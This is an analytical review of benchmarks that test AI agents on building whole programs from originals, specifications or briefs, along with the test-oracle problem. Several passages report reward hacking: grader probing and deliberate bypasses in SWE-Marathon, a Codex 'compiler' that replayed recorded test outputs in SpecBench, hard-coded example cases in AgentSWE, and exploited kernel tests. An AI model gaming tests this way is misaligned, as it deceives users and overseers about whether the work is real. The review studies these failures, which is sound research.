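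In one experiment, ProgramBench required agents to write in a different language from the original, which would prevent them from reciting the code word for word. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 did noticeably worse, all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the others hardly changed. The two Claude models might have done worse because they could no longer recite memorised code, or because they were using a less suitable language. Memorisation does not explain the GPT models' improvement. ProgramBench suggests that models are poor judges of which language suits them, and that the rule may have pushed some of them towards one they handle better.

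The copies also don't look much like the originals, which indicates that the agents weren't reproducing the source code from memory. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median copy had 1,173 lines in 3 files, while the median original had 3,068 lines in 15 files. Agents chose Python for 36% of all runs, although none of the original programs was written mainly in Python.

The models might still have been using what they remembered of the original program. A model can reproduce the exact logic of a function it saw in training, including arbitrary fixed values, in code that looks quite different. It may also have read years of manuals and forum discussions about SQLite, but this is less of a problem because an experienced database engineer has that knowledge too. A cleaner test would use private programs written after the model's training and screened for close similarity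 to public code. ProgramBench's method could produce such tasks from any company's unpublished software, because it only needs a project that compiles into a program.

### A compiler and a browser

Some of the largest known software projects built by AI agents were not part of any benchmark. ProgramBench cites two from early 2026 as signs that people were already handing whole projects to agents. Both teams chose software that already existed in other forms, which gave the agents something to check their work against.

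*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, Anthropic) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long, cost just under $20,000 to produce, and could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three types of processor. The agents had test suites that people had written for other compilers, and these worked well until the agents tried to compile the kernel. Compiling the kernel is a single large task, so every agent ran into the same bug at the same time and they overwrote each other's fixes.

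Carlini solved this by using GCC, a long-established C compiler, as an oracle. The test setup compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it didn't, the fault was somewhere in that selection, and the agents could narrow it down by moving files back to GCC. Each agent could then work on different files. The new compiler still had serious weaknesses. It relied on GCC for one early step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its machine code ran more slowly than the code GCC produced with all optimisations turned off. A test that checks only whether the kernel works gives agents no reason to make that code faster.

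Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used hundreds of agents to build a web browser. They ran for close to a week and produced more than a million lines of code. The agents could consult the published standards for browsers, which are unusually thorough, but checking whether a page looks right is harder than checking whether a kernel starts. Two good browsers can draw the same page slightly differently, so requiring an exact match with an existing browser would reject acceptable work. Outside programmers who tried the published code found that it didn't compile at first. Once it did, Simon Willison could load real websites, which were readable but had obvious glitches.

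The compiler is better evidence of what agents can do than the browser project, because anyone can check whether the compiler builds a working Linux kernel. The browser project has ten times as many lines, but its million lines mainly show that the agents can produce a lot of code.

### What the original has already decided

ProgramBench describes every design decision as the model's to make, which is true of the program's internals. The agent picks the language, the data structures and how to divide the code into files, and no test penalises an unusual choice or rewards a good one. Most of the solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests had between one and three code files, and a copy can pass even if it runs far more slowly or uses far more memory than the original.

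When an agent copies an existing program, the original developers have already decided everything a user would notice. An agent that copies SQLite doesn't choose the query language, how to handle conflicting changes, or what kind of database to build. SQLite suits programs that read and change a few records at a time, while DuckDB suits people who add up whole columns. The builder of the parcel-locker database would have to weigh these two uses against each other, but neither the SQLite nor the DuckDB task in ProgramBench includes that decision.

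A reader commenting on Epoch AI's launch announcement objected that most of MirrorCode's programs are collections of standard functions with little overall architecture. On this view, agents succeed because the work divides into small pieces. This describes gotree reasonably well, since its 40-odd commands are largely separate. It fits pkl less well, because pkl is a programming language, and the parts of a language depend heavily on one another. For instance, a rule for how variables work affects nearly every other feature.

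Copying does test one skill that bug fixing mostly doesn't: finding out what is required. Clark considers this the more important half of the MirrorCode result, since the agents learned how an unfamiliar program worked purely by using it. ProgramBench likewise compares running the original program to asking a product manager questions. But running the program settles every question immediately and, apart from the few cases that the test-writers throw out, gives the same result each time. People can't always give such clear answers. The locker company's finance team, for example, may not know how long it can wait for its nightly totals until they first arrive late.

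## Benchmarks that start from a written specification or a product brief

A builder who has no original program to run must learn what the client wants from a text or from people. The text may be a published standard that covers every edge case, or a short request that leaves most things open. Benchmarks have used both, as well as texts with levels of detail in between. Grading the result fairly is harder when the text specifies less.

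### Published standards

Standards for file formats, protocols and programming languages are among the most complete specifications, because strangers must be able to build compatible programs from them without consulting each other. *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets 22 tasks based on standards and similar reference documents. Agents must build programs such as a reader for C code that follows the language's 1999 standard, a decoder for WebAssembly (a code format that web browsers run), and a solver for large logic problems. Each task requires 1,000 to 10,000 lines of core code, or weeks to months of work for an experienced developer.

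The agent receives the standard, a task statement, and the names and types of the public functions it must write. It also gets a tenth of the tests. The rest are hidden, but the agent can submit its work repeatedly and learn each time whether it passes.

All the code must be in MoonBit, a young programming language with few libraries. Zhang and colleagues chose it to limit contamination, since training data contains little MoonBit code and a web search won't turn up a finished solution. This protection is only partial, because training data probably includes many C parsers written in other languages, and models could reuse their structure. MoonBit also lets a benchmark author declare a function's name and types while leaving its body empty, and the compiler rejects any program that doesn't match the declared interface.

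In February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex solved 19 of the 22 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15. Both solved all six easy tasks, while most of the weaker models solved at most two of them. So the leading models of early 2026 could build fairly large programs when the text specified nearly all of their behaviour.

### Project statements and requirements documents

University programming assignments specify somewhat less than a standard does. For *ProjDevBench*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with about 2,800 problems from an online judge, a website that compiles and tests students' programs. They kept the 20 that best resembled real projects, including interpreters, management systems and storage components. Each problem statement describes the functions, the input and output formats, and the time and memory limits. The agent may submit between 2 and 18 times, depending on the problem,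 and the judge reports the type of failure.

Tests provide 80% of the score. The other 20% comes from a code review, done partly by scripts and partly by a language model, that looks for broken rules such as the use of a banned library. GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's harness, got the best score in February 2026, at 77.85 out of 100. The acceptance rate across all agents, including much weaker ones, was 27.38%. Unlike the score, it gives no partial credit. Running out of time accounted for 14% of failures. ProgramBench, by contrast, doesn't test speed.

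Some of the 20 problems come with a partly finished codebase and others with none. In Codex, GPT-5 scored 79 on the tests with starting code and 69 without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 66 to 32. The two groups contain different problems, so the missing code may not explain the whole drop.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) objected in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* that earlier benchmarks gave agents the tests or a code skeleton, whereas a real client supplies only requirements. Their benchmark, E2EDevBench, uses 50 Python projects, ten from each quarter between early 2024 and early 2025. A language model drafts a requirements document from each project's code, and people correct it. The agent gets the document and can name and arrange everything as it likes.

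This freedom makes grading harder, because the original project's tests call functions that the new program may not have. Zeng and colleagues use a second agent to rewrite the tests to fit whatever the first agent built. A language model then uses the requirements, the code and the test results to mark each requirement as implemented or not. It does this three times, and a requirement counts as met only if it is marked as implemented every time. In November 2025 the best agents met about half of the requirements. They more often left a requirement out than implemented it wrongly.

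The method preserves the builder's freedom, but the tests differ slightly from program to program. The second agent may fail a working feature if it misreads an unusual design, or pass a broken one if it adapts a test too generously.

*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by fixing the interface in advance. Its 17 tasks are derived from open-source projects in six languages. For each task, the agent gets a requirements document, an interface contract and an empty workspace. It has to pass all the tests without seeing them.

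In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved 15 of the 17, at a total cost of about $81. On the two it failed, it passed 505 of 507 tests and 308 of 320. No model solved the second, a library of navigation filters, which estimate position and movement from sensor readings. Weaker models often came close too. Of the 121 failed submissions that Yang and colleagues could grade in full, 95 passed at least 90% of the tests.

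There are two reasons to be cautious about the top score. The first 11 source projects are famous, so models have almost certainly seen them in training, and changing the project names doesn't stop a model from recognising them. The score also depends on the harness. GPT-6 Astra solved only 12 tasks in OpenCode, an open-source harness, though some of that difference may be luck because each task was run only once.

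### What one line of a contract decides

One Zero2Repo task is to write a parser for TOML, a format for settings files. The parser must let users supply their own way of converting numbers like 0.1, without affecting whole numbers. Computers usually store such numbers as close binary approximations, but a program that handles money may need the exact values.

A hidden test has to call something to check this. The contract therefore includes the following line of Python:

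`tomlparse.loads(s, *, parse_float=float)`

The test supplies Python's exact decimal type as the converter, gives the parser the text "0.1", and checks that exactly 0.1 comes back. Without the line, the test couldn't know how to ask for exact numbers. But the line also makes several design decisions:

- The parser takes the whole text at once. It could instead have read a file piece by piece, which would suit very large files.
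- Users control the conversion by passing in a function. A simple switch for exact numbers would have been easier to understand, though less flexible.
- Users choose a converter each time they call the parser. They could instead have set it once for the whole program.
- Ordinary approximate numbers are the default. A designer who cared most about money would probably have made exact numbers the default.

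Some of these alternatives would satisfy the written requirement equally well, but all would fail the test if they replaced the agreed call. The line also helps the agent by reminding it that the feature exists.

The loss is small for a settings parser, since most such parsers look alike, but greater for the parcel-locker database. To test that two customers never receive a code for the same compartment, a grader might specify a call such as `reserve(station, parcel_size)`. That call requires the database to pick the compartment, though the builder might have left the choice to the phone app. A contract that made every sentence of the brief testable would fix most of the interface and much of the data model.

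### Clones of well-known products

A benchmark can test software through its graphical interface without naming the software's functions. Five of the 20 tasks in *SWE-Marathon*, from June 2026, are to build working versions of Excel, Slack, Mastodon, the payment service Stripe and Amazon's storage service S3. In four of these, one of the graders is a computer-use agent, a model that looks at the screen, clicks and types as a person would. A button can therefore be anywhere the agent can find it.

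Scripted tests check the parts that aren't visible. For the Slack clone, 129 tests cover its API (the calls other programs use to communicate with it), 11 cover its gateway to an older chat system, and 3 cover how it survives a crash. The final score is the lower of the scripted and on-screen results, so a working server with an unusable screen fails.

Most tasks also include some visible tests. *SWE-Marathon* argues that hiding every test in very long tasks may force task authors to write over-specific instructions, because the agent has no other way to discover its misunderstandings. Visible tests can therefore replace part of the specification, but they also settle design questions and give the agent a target other than the product.

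No combination of model and harness passed more than 30% of its runs. Experts estimated that the tasks would take a person 40 to 400 hours, while the agents had 2 to 10 hours and weren't told the limit.

A language model reviewed the records of all 1,300 runs and found attempts at reward hacking, such as probing the grader or reading a solution file, in 13.8% of them. In 10.2% of runs, the delivered program contained a deliberate bypass. The rate was 26% for GPT-5.5, 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Attempts were most common in tasks that required reconstructing existing software.

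None of the 132 bypasses the review identified earned a passing score. This is reassuring about the defences, but the review may have missed cheating that left no trace, and *SWE-Marathon* treats its rates as lower bounds.

*SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) added 12 clones of business products such as Calendly, Shopify and Notion. Each specification includes the product's name, a detailed description of its API, instructions for starting the program, and the port it should use. The agent chooses the architecture. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score, passing an average of 74% of the checks.

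Agents were good at logins and at creating and editing records, but often failed at the products' main functions. Of the 24 Shopify clones, 22 sold the last item in stock to two customers who checked out at the same moment, and 16 of the 24 Calendly clones let two people book the same slot. The locker company would have the same problem if two customers received codes for the same compartment.

Chauhan and colleagues summarise this by comparing each product's best-scoring group of tests with its worst, such as 72% against 8% for Shopify. This comparison would show a gap even if the scores varied at random. The worst group also isn't always core logic. Clones of HubSpot, which manages sales contacts, score 0% on their worst group, and they also score 0% on on-screen tests. GPT-5.5 passed about 85% of HubSpot's scripted checks but only 14% of its on-screen ones, which suggests that it wrote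 much of the logic but failed to connect it to the screen.

Clone tasks are also less open-ended than they look. "Build something like Calendly" is a short brief, but it relies on years of decisions that Calendly's designers have already made, and the models' training data probably includes a lot about the resulting product.

### How a simulated client holds back requirements

Real briefs usually leave things out, and a good builder asks about them. To test this, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAE-Bench*, created 480 tasks with missing information and a simulated client who has it. They prepare each task as follows:

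1. They take an open-source project and derive a full requirements document from it, along with tests of its behaviour. The document averages 6,764 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words.
2. They rewrite the document as a vague request of about 200 words.
3. They turn each omitted point into a record with a prepared answer and a list of phrases that should trigger it.
4. They let the agent ask up to 16 questions. A language model compares each question with the records and replies with up to three of the prepared answers. If nothing matches, it gives a stock reply.

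The simulated client never sees the original code or the hidden tests, so it can't leak them. Limiting it to prepared answers also keeps it from inventing requirements that the tests don't check.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, passing 38.2% of the test cases. No model produced more than 13 perfect programs across the 480 tasks.

Asking more questions didn't reliably help. In a trial on 50 of the smaller tasks, GLM-5.1 scored 22.9% when limited to 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24, even though it learned more of the hidden requirements as the limit rose. Peng and colleagues also gave agents all the prepared answers at the start, but four of the six models still did worse than with the original requirements document. This suggests that they had trouble combining scattered answers.

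The largest improvement came from making the work easier to check. The client would already give GLM-5.1 example inputs and outputs on request. When Peng and colleagues placed the same examples in its workspace as ready-to-run files, its score rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, even though it uncovered slightly fewer of the hidden requirements. Visible tests had a similar effect in FeatureBench.

### A client and a pile of business records

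*$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can build a customer-service agent for an airline, a shop, a phone company or a bank. Engineers at Sierra, a company that makes such agents, built the benchmark. The requirements are scattered across handbooks, emails, spreadsheets, screenshots and recorded calls. In some of the 53 tasks, a simulated client also has 20 to 25 requirements that appear nowhere else.

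The contract specifies only how to run the finished agent. For grading, simulated customers talk to the agent, and a conversation passes if the business's database ends up in the correct state and the customer received the right information. Since customers make requests in ordinary language, grading doesn't depend on how the builder organised the program.

In September 2026 the best builder, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 23.9% of the conversations. Agents that an expert built with a model's help passed 82.2%. The expert already knew all the requirements, so the second result shows that the tasks are possible, but not how well a person would do with the same records and client.

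Much of the difficulty is in finding the requirements. The bank's rules contain 2,969 separate facts, compared with 155 or fewer for each of the other businesses. Claude Opus 5 passed only 5.9% of the bank's conversations. On tasks that used the bank's full records, builders searched for keywords and opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files.

The builders also rarely spoke to the client, doing so in only 0.3% of their actions. One builder searched three times for a memo mentioned in the records, decided that the gap was "inherent to the task", and delivered its agent without the rule. The client would have given it the missing figure, $2,500, if asked. Among builds with a client, those that asked no questions averaged 16% and those that asked four or more averaged 50%. Part of this difference may come from better builders asking more questions.

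Unlike most of the others, the benchmark also provides some evidence about design. Shi and colleagues found that 92% of the agents had the same basic structure, a single model that calls tools in a loop. In one trial on the phone company's tasks, they gave the builder a one-line hint to sort customers by what they want and review each action before taking it, and the score rose from 31% to 67%. The builder could evidently carry out the better design, but didn't use it without the hint.

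### When the user is a model

In these experiments, language models play both the client and the customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how closely simulated users resemble people. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks from $\tau$-bench, an earlier test of customer-service agents, and compared these people with 31 models in the same role.

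The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They gave complete information at the start, seldom seemed unsure, and quietly tried something else when the agent made a mistake, whereas people were more likely to push back. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real people. Using a more capable model to simulate them didn't reliably fix this. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

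The people in the study were following instructions about what their customer wanted, and real customers may be even harder to work with. Commissioning software also differs from changing a flight, but in both cases requirements would be easier to collect from a cooperative client who answers every question fully.

The ICAE-Bench client can't volunteer everything, because it can return only the records that match a question. However, it gave the stock reply to between 20% and 29% of questions, depending on the model asking. Some of those questions were probably irrelevant, but others may have been sensible ones that it failed to match.

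The choice of client model also affects the score. When Peng and colleagues changed only the client, from DeepSeek-V3.2 to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GLM-5.1 learned more of the hidden requirements (75.2%, up from 63.8%) but scored lower (27.4%, down from 37.4%).

A more basic limitation is that the simulated client always has the answer. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they made their records consistent and put every fact somewhere the builder could find it, whereas real clients contradict each other and change their minds. The locker company may have no view on whether lockers should open when the servers lose contact. A good builder would explain the risks and make a recommendation, which the company might accept or reject. Neither a client built from prepared answers nor the runnable originals in MirrorCode can take part in that conversation.

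### Commissions without a reference solution

*AgentSWE* goes further in one respect, because its tasks have no reference solution. Ten of the 25 tasks are to build a complete new agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs, ten are to add new features to existing agents, and five are to get a better score on an existing benchmark. The builder has no client to question. For the new agents and features, the builder gets a written requirement and two example cases, and a language model grades the result on six hidden cases, using a rubric based on the requirement.

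In October 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest average score for new agents, at 19.1 out of 100, and tied with GPT-5.5 for the highest average for added features, at 31.6. The main comparison didn't include the strongest models of that month, such as GPT-6 Astra.

Builders often satisfied the examples and little else. Eleven of the new agents scored at least 90 on the two visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones, and one of them had the visible cases hard-coded. The hidden cases tested only what the written requirement covered, so the builders had failed to apply the parts of the text that the examples didn't illustrate.

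Examples still helped. In repeated trials of the PDF task, the average score was 0 with no examples, 34.3 with two and 33.2 with four. Scores also varied a lot between attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol built one of the added features three times under the same conditions and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5.

Without a reference solution, the builder is free to choose a design, but a low score is harder to interpret. *AgentSWE* gives no human score for comparison, and no known solution confirms that 100 is achievable.

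### Why the scores are hard to compare

The scores tend to fall as the text becomes less complete, but the benchmarks differ in several other ways.

| Benchmark | Help while working | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-AGI | A tenth of the tests, and a verdict on each submission | Tasks with every test passed | 86% |
| ProjDevBench | A verdict on each submission | Points for tests and code review | 78 of 100 |
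| E2EDevBench | No tests | Requirements met | About 50% |
| Zero2Repo | No tests | Tasks with every test passed | 88% |
| SWE-Marathon | Visible tests in most tasks | Runs that pass | Under 30% |
| SWE-Marathon-Ext | No tests | Checks passed | 74% |
| ICAE-Bench | Answers to 16 questions | Test cases passed | 38% |
| $\tau^\tau$-bench | A client in some tasks | Conversations passed, minus a penalty for overspending | 24% |
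| AgentSWE, new agents | Scores on two examples | Rubric points | 19 of 100 |

The scoring rule alone can change how results compare. Under Zero2Repo's rule that every test must pass, the best ICAE-Bench result would be below 3%. Model release dates also affect the comparison, since E2EDevBench's 50% comes from 2025 models and Zero2Repo's top score comes from a model released about a year later. GPT-6 Astra might do much better on E2EDevBench.

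An agent may score low because it is poor at design, or because the grader requires a detail the agent had no good way to learn. High scores are also ambiguous, since the agent may be able to build whole programs or the contract may have already specified the difficult part. Changing one condition within a single benchmark gives better evidence. The ready-to-run examples in ICAE-Bench and the one-line hint in $\tau^\tau$-bench both produced large gains, so at least some of the low scores come from poor checking and a narrow choice of designs, not from an inability to write the code.

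No comparable experiment has measured how much an interface contract helps. Someone could measure this by running the Zero2Repo tasks with and without the contract and adapting the tests to each program as Zeng and colleagues do. If GPT-6 Astra still solved most of the 17 tasks without the contract, its score would be much stronger evidence of how well it does open-ended work.

### The combination that nobody tests

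Agents build large systems from long specifications in SWE-AGI and large products with a familiar design in SWE-Marathon. $\tau^\tau$-bench and AgentSWE require new designs, but the systems are mostly customer-service agents and other tools for one recurring job, and the agents building them get far more material than a short brief. None of these benchmarks combines a large, new system, a short brief, and grading that allows any design that serves the client well.

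ICAE-Bench looks closest to the parcel-locker brief. Its requests are about as long, and the original projects average 35,533 lines. But its tests come from those projects, so an agent fails if it chooses a different but equally sensible behaviour. The locker company has no finished database that a benchmark author could take the answers from.

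## Tests as graders of large programs

A hidden test needs a correct answer to compare with the program's output. If the locker company's new database reports how many parcels each courier delivered last month, the grader needs the real totals. At 2 million updates a day and about seven updates per parcel, the report would cover roughly 8.6 million parcels. Nobody can count those by hand, and a second program written to count them may have its own mistakes.

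### The oracle problem

Software testers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling whether a program's output is correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. They found that researchers had made much more progress in generating test inputs than in checking the outputs.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) illustrates the problem with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A tester can easily run the function on 1900 and see that it returns "false". To know whether that is correct, the tester needs the rule that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

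A large program has to behave correctly in far more situations than anyone has written down. Barr and colleagues define "ground truth" as an imaginary oracle that is always right, and add that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. A real oracle can be unsound, meaning it accepts some incorrect behavior, or incomplete, meaning it rejects some correct behavior. The SWE-bench test that required a function named "get_annotation" was incomplete because it rejected working solutions. A test that checks only whether a program finishes without an error is unsound because it accepts wrong answers.

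In open-ended projects, people may disagree about what counts as correct behaviour. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a system has a single correct oracle, since one engineer or user may expect different behaviour from another. For example, when parcel lockers lose contact with their servers, a courier with a full van may want the doors to open anyway, while the support staff may want them to stay shut to avoid the resulting conflicts. A test that enforced either preference would grade the builder on a decision the brief left open.

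### Finding errors without knowing the answer

Testers can often tell that an output is wrong without knowing the right one. A crash, for instance, is nearly always a fault, whatever the program is for. To catch less obvious faults, a tester can compare the outputs of several programs, check properties that must always hold, or check that the outputs for related inputs are consistent with each other.

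Yang, Chen and colleagues used the first method in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs. A script compiles each one with several compilers, runs the resulting programs and compares their output. If one compiler's result differs from the rest, that compiler probably has a bug. One function that exposed a bug checks whether 1 is greater than 255, and the version of the GCC compiler that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 compiled it into code that returns true.

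Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

The method works only if each input has a single correct output. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where compilers may legitimately differ. Csmith's programs must not depend on any of them, and this requirement accounts for most of the complexity of the 40,000-line tool. Two good locker databases would also differ, for example in which free compartment they assign to a parcel, and a simple comparison would report each difference as a bug.

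Comparison also fails if the programs make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. Programs that coding agents write from one specification seem to be less independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus found this in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which repeated a classic experiment from 1986. The task is to decide from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. Ron and colleagues had 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language each write a program for it, and kept the 48 that passed 200 random tests.

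They then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from one geometry problem. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Some programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be enormous when the points are almost in a line, even though a smaller circle may contain them.

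When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, average failures still fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But the worst groups failed 419 times, probably because at least two members shared a mistake. A grader that used such a vote as its oracle would mark a correct program wrong on the inputs where the vote failed.

The second method needs no other program, because it checks a property that should hold whatever design the builder chooses. In the locker database, for example, no compartment should ever have valid codes for two customers. A grader could send 10,000 reservations, many of them at the same moment, and check for duplicates without knowing which compartment each customer ought to get. A database that refused every reservation would pass this check, so the grader would need a second property, such as that a station always accepts a parcel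 when it has a suitable free compartment.

Someone has to think of these properties. Tools such as Daikon can suggest some by observing a program as it runs, but many of their suggestions are wrong. Barr and colleagues cite a study of Java programs in which people misclassified half of Daikon's incorrect suggestions. A tool that learned properties from an agent's own program might also treat the agent's bugs as correct behaviour.

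The third method, metamorphic testing, checks a relation between outputs. For example, Barr and colleagues consider a program that computes $e^x$. A tester who doesn't know the value of $e^{0.3}$ still knows that $e^{0.3} \times e^{-0.3} = 1$. The tester can therefore run the program on 0.3 and −0.3 and check that the product of the results is 1. A search for pages that contain either of two words should find at least as many pages as a search for one of them. In the locker database, each courier's monthly total should equal the sum of the daily totals.

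An incorrect program can also satisfy such relations. A program that computed $2^x$ instead of $e^x$ would pass the multiplication test, and a database that never recorded deliveries on Sundays would still have matching daily and monthly totals. A grader can reduce this risk by combining many checks, but none proves the program is correct.

### What a test score can establish

*ProgramBench* requires a copy to pass every test, so the score depends heavily on the number of tests. A program with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each test has a $0.999^{770}$, or 46%, chance of passing all 770 tests in a median task. The following table applies this calculation to the smallest, median and largest test suites.

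| Tests in the suite | Chance that a program with a 99.9% pass rate passes them all | Failure rate still possible if all pass (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 224 | 80% | 1.3% |
| 770 | 46% | 0.39% |
| 14,645 | About 1 in 2.3 million | 0.02% |

A program that almost always works would therefore probably pass the smallest suite and almost certainly fail the largest. If larger projects have larger suites, which seems likely, this makes models look worse at large projects than they are.

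The share of tests passed avoids this problem, but it gives every test equal weight. Only 3 of the 143 scripted tests for SWE-Marathon's Slack clone check that it survives a crash, so a clone that lost every message in a crash could still pass 98% of them. *ProgramBench* uses the share of tests passed only to compare models, and warns that it doesn't reliably track how much of a program works.

A perfect score doesn't show that a program never fails. Suppose the 770 tests are a random sample of how people use the program, and it passes all of them. If the program fails a fraction $p$ of the time, its chance of passing every test is $(1-p)^{770}$. That chance is 5% when $p$ is 0.39%, so a perfect score can't rule out failure rates below 0.39% at 95% confidence. The last column of the table uses the same calculation.

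A failure rate of 0.39% might be acceptable in a calendar utility. The locker company's database handles 2 million updates on a normal day, so at that rate it could get almost 8,000 of them wrong. To show with the same confidence that the database makes no more than one error a day on average, the company would need to run about 6 million random tests without a failure.

The missile experiment shows how little a small test suite can rule out. Its worst program failed about 1% of the million inputs but had passed all 200 initial tests, and a program with that failure rate should pass 200 tests about one time in eight. Software that lives depend on would need an impossible number of tests. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper, Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical testing can't establish the reliability such software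 needs. They add that running several versions of a program doesn't solve this, because experiments can't show that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

Benchmark tests aren't a random sample of real use. The test-writing agent in *ProgramBench* looks for code that its existing tests haven't run, so its tests may cover an obscure option as thoroughly as one that everybody uses. The score could therefore overstate or understate how well a program works for its users, and the calculation above can't correct for this.

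Tests can run most of a program's code and still miss bugs. The tests in *ProgramBench* run about 80% of the lines on average, but a line can work in one situation and fail in another. When Yang and colleagues added Csmith's random programs to the existing test suites of the GCC and LLVM compilers, the share of compiler code that ran hardly changed. The random programs still exposed bugs that the existing suites had missed, because these programs combined ordinary features of C in unusual ways.

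### SpecBench and the gap between visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Weco AI released in May, also focuses on combinations of features. Each of its 30 tasks has two test suites. The visible suite, which the agent can run without limit, mostly tests one feature at a time. The hidden suite combines the same features the way a user might.

In a database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test might require all three in one query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, and for every task Zhao and colleagues have a reference program that passes both suites. They measure reward hacking as the visible score minus the hidden score.

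The tasks range from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel, with reference programs of about 1,500 and 110,000 lines respectively. Agents receive a specification and starter code with unfinished functions.

| Size of reference program | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Average hidden tests | Lines per visible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 102 | 96 |
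| 10,000 to 25,000 | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 80 | 209 |
| 25,000 and over | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 99 | 844 |

Zhao and colleagues tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. An outer program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its code and selected which version to build on next. Across roughly 2,000 runs, nearly all the agents came close to a perfect visible score, but their hidden scores varied much more. Claude Code's average gap between its visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the outer program selected versions.

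Weaker models tended to have larger gaps than stronger ones, even though their visible scores were almost the same. A developer who saw only those scores would have little reason to choose the stronger model. More attempts didn't reliably shrink the gaps, and in some settings the largest gaps grew as the agents kept working.

The most blatant case came from the task of writing a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC and recorded their output. It then delivered a 2,900-line "compiler" that was mostly a lookup table. If the input program matched one of those tests, the compiler produced code that printed the recorded output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

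Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The outer program selected by score on the visible tests, so it discarded this compiler in favor of the lookup table that Codex wrote later, which scored higher.

Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, agents wrote parts that worked separately but not together. One database had separate code for joining, grouping and filtering, with no shared record of which columns a query was using. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join.

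Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, though they acknowledge that it isn't deliberate. The label is misleading here. Human programmers also write parts that pass their own tests but fail when combined, which is why software teams test whole systems as well as parts. The gap is a good measure of how far the visible score overstates a program's quality, but not of how often agents cheat.

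An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, has a similar problem. In it, agents tried to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. In 73.8% of cases, a kernel became faster in isolation but didn't speed up the training of a full model. Some of these agents had exploited the test, for example by writing code that worked only for particular data sizes. But even a real improvement would barely change the total training time if the kernel took up only 1% of it.

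The same study tested having the models review their own work for signs of cheating. When they did this after a randomly chosen 15% of steps, the cheating rate on kernels fell from 78.5% to 61.5%. The rate didn't fall when they reviewed after 10% or 20% of steps, and some versions of the review raised it on a second set of tasks. These results are weak support for self-review as a remedy.

### How far the slope can go

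The abstract of *SpecBench* reports that the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The main text gives the figure as 27 and says it is for the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The average gap also grows with size, but Zhao and colleagues give no slope for it. They report an $R^2$ of 0.21, so size accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

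A slope of 28 points per tenfold increase can be written as

$$\text{gap}(L) = \text{gap}(L_0) + 28 \log_{10}\left(\frac{L}{L_0}\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of lines in the reference program and $L_0$ is any starting size. Doubling the size adds 8.4 points. Going from 1,000 lines to 100,000 is two tenfold increases, so it adds 56. A gap of 10 points at 1,000 lines would become 66 at 100,000.

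The line can't continue indefinitely in either direction. The gap reaches its maximum of 100 points when programs pass every visible test and no hidden ones. It can fall below zero if programs do better on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, but a negative gap makes no sense as a measure of hacking.

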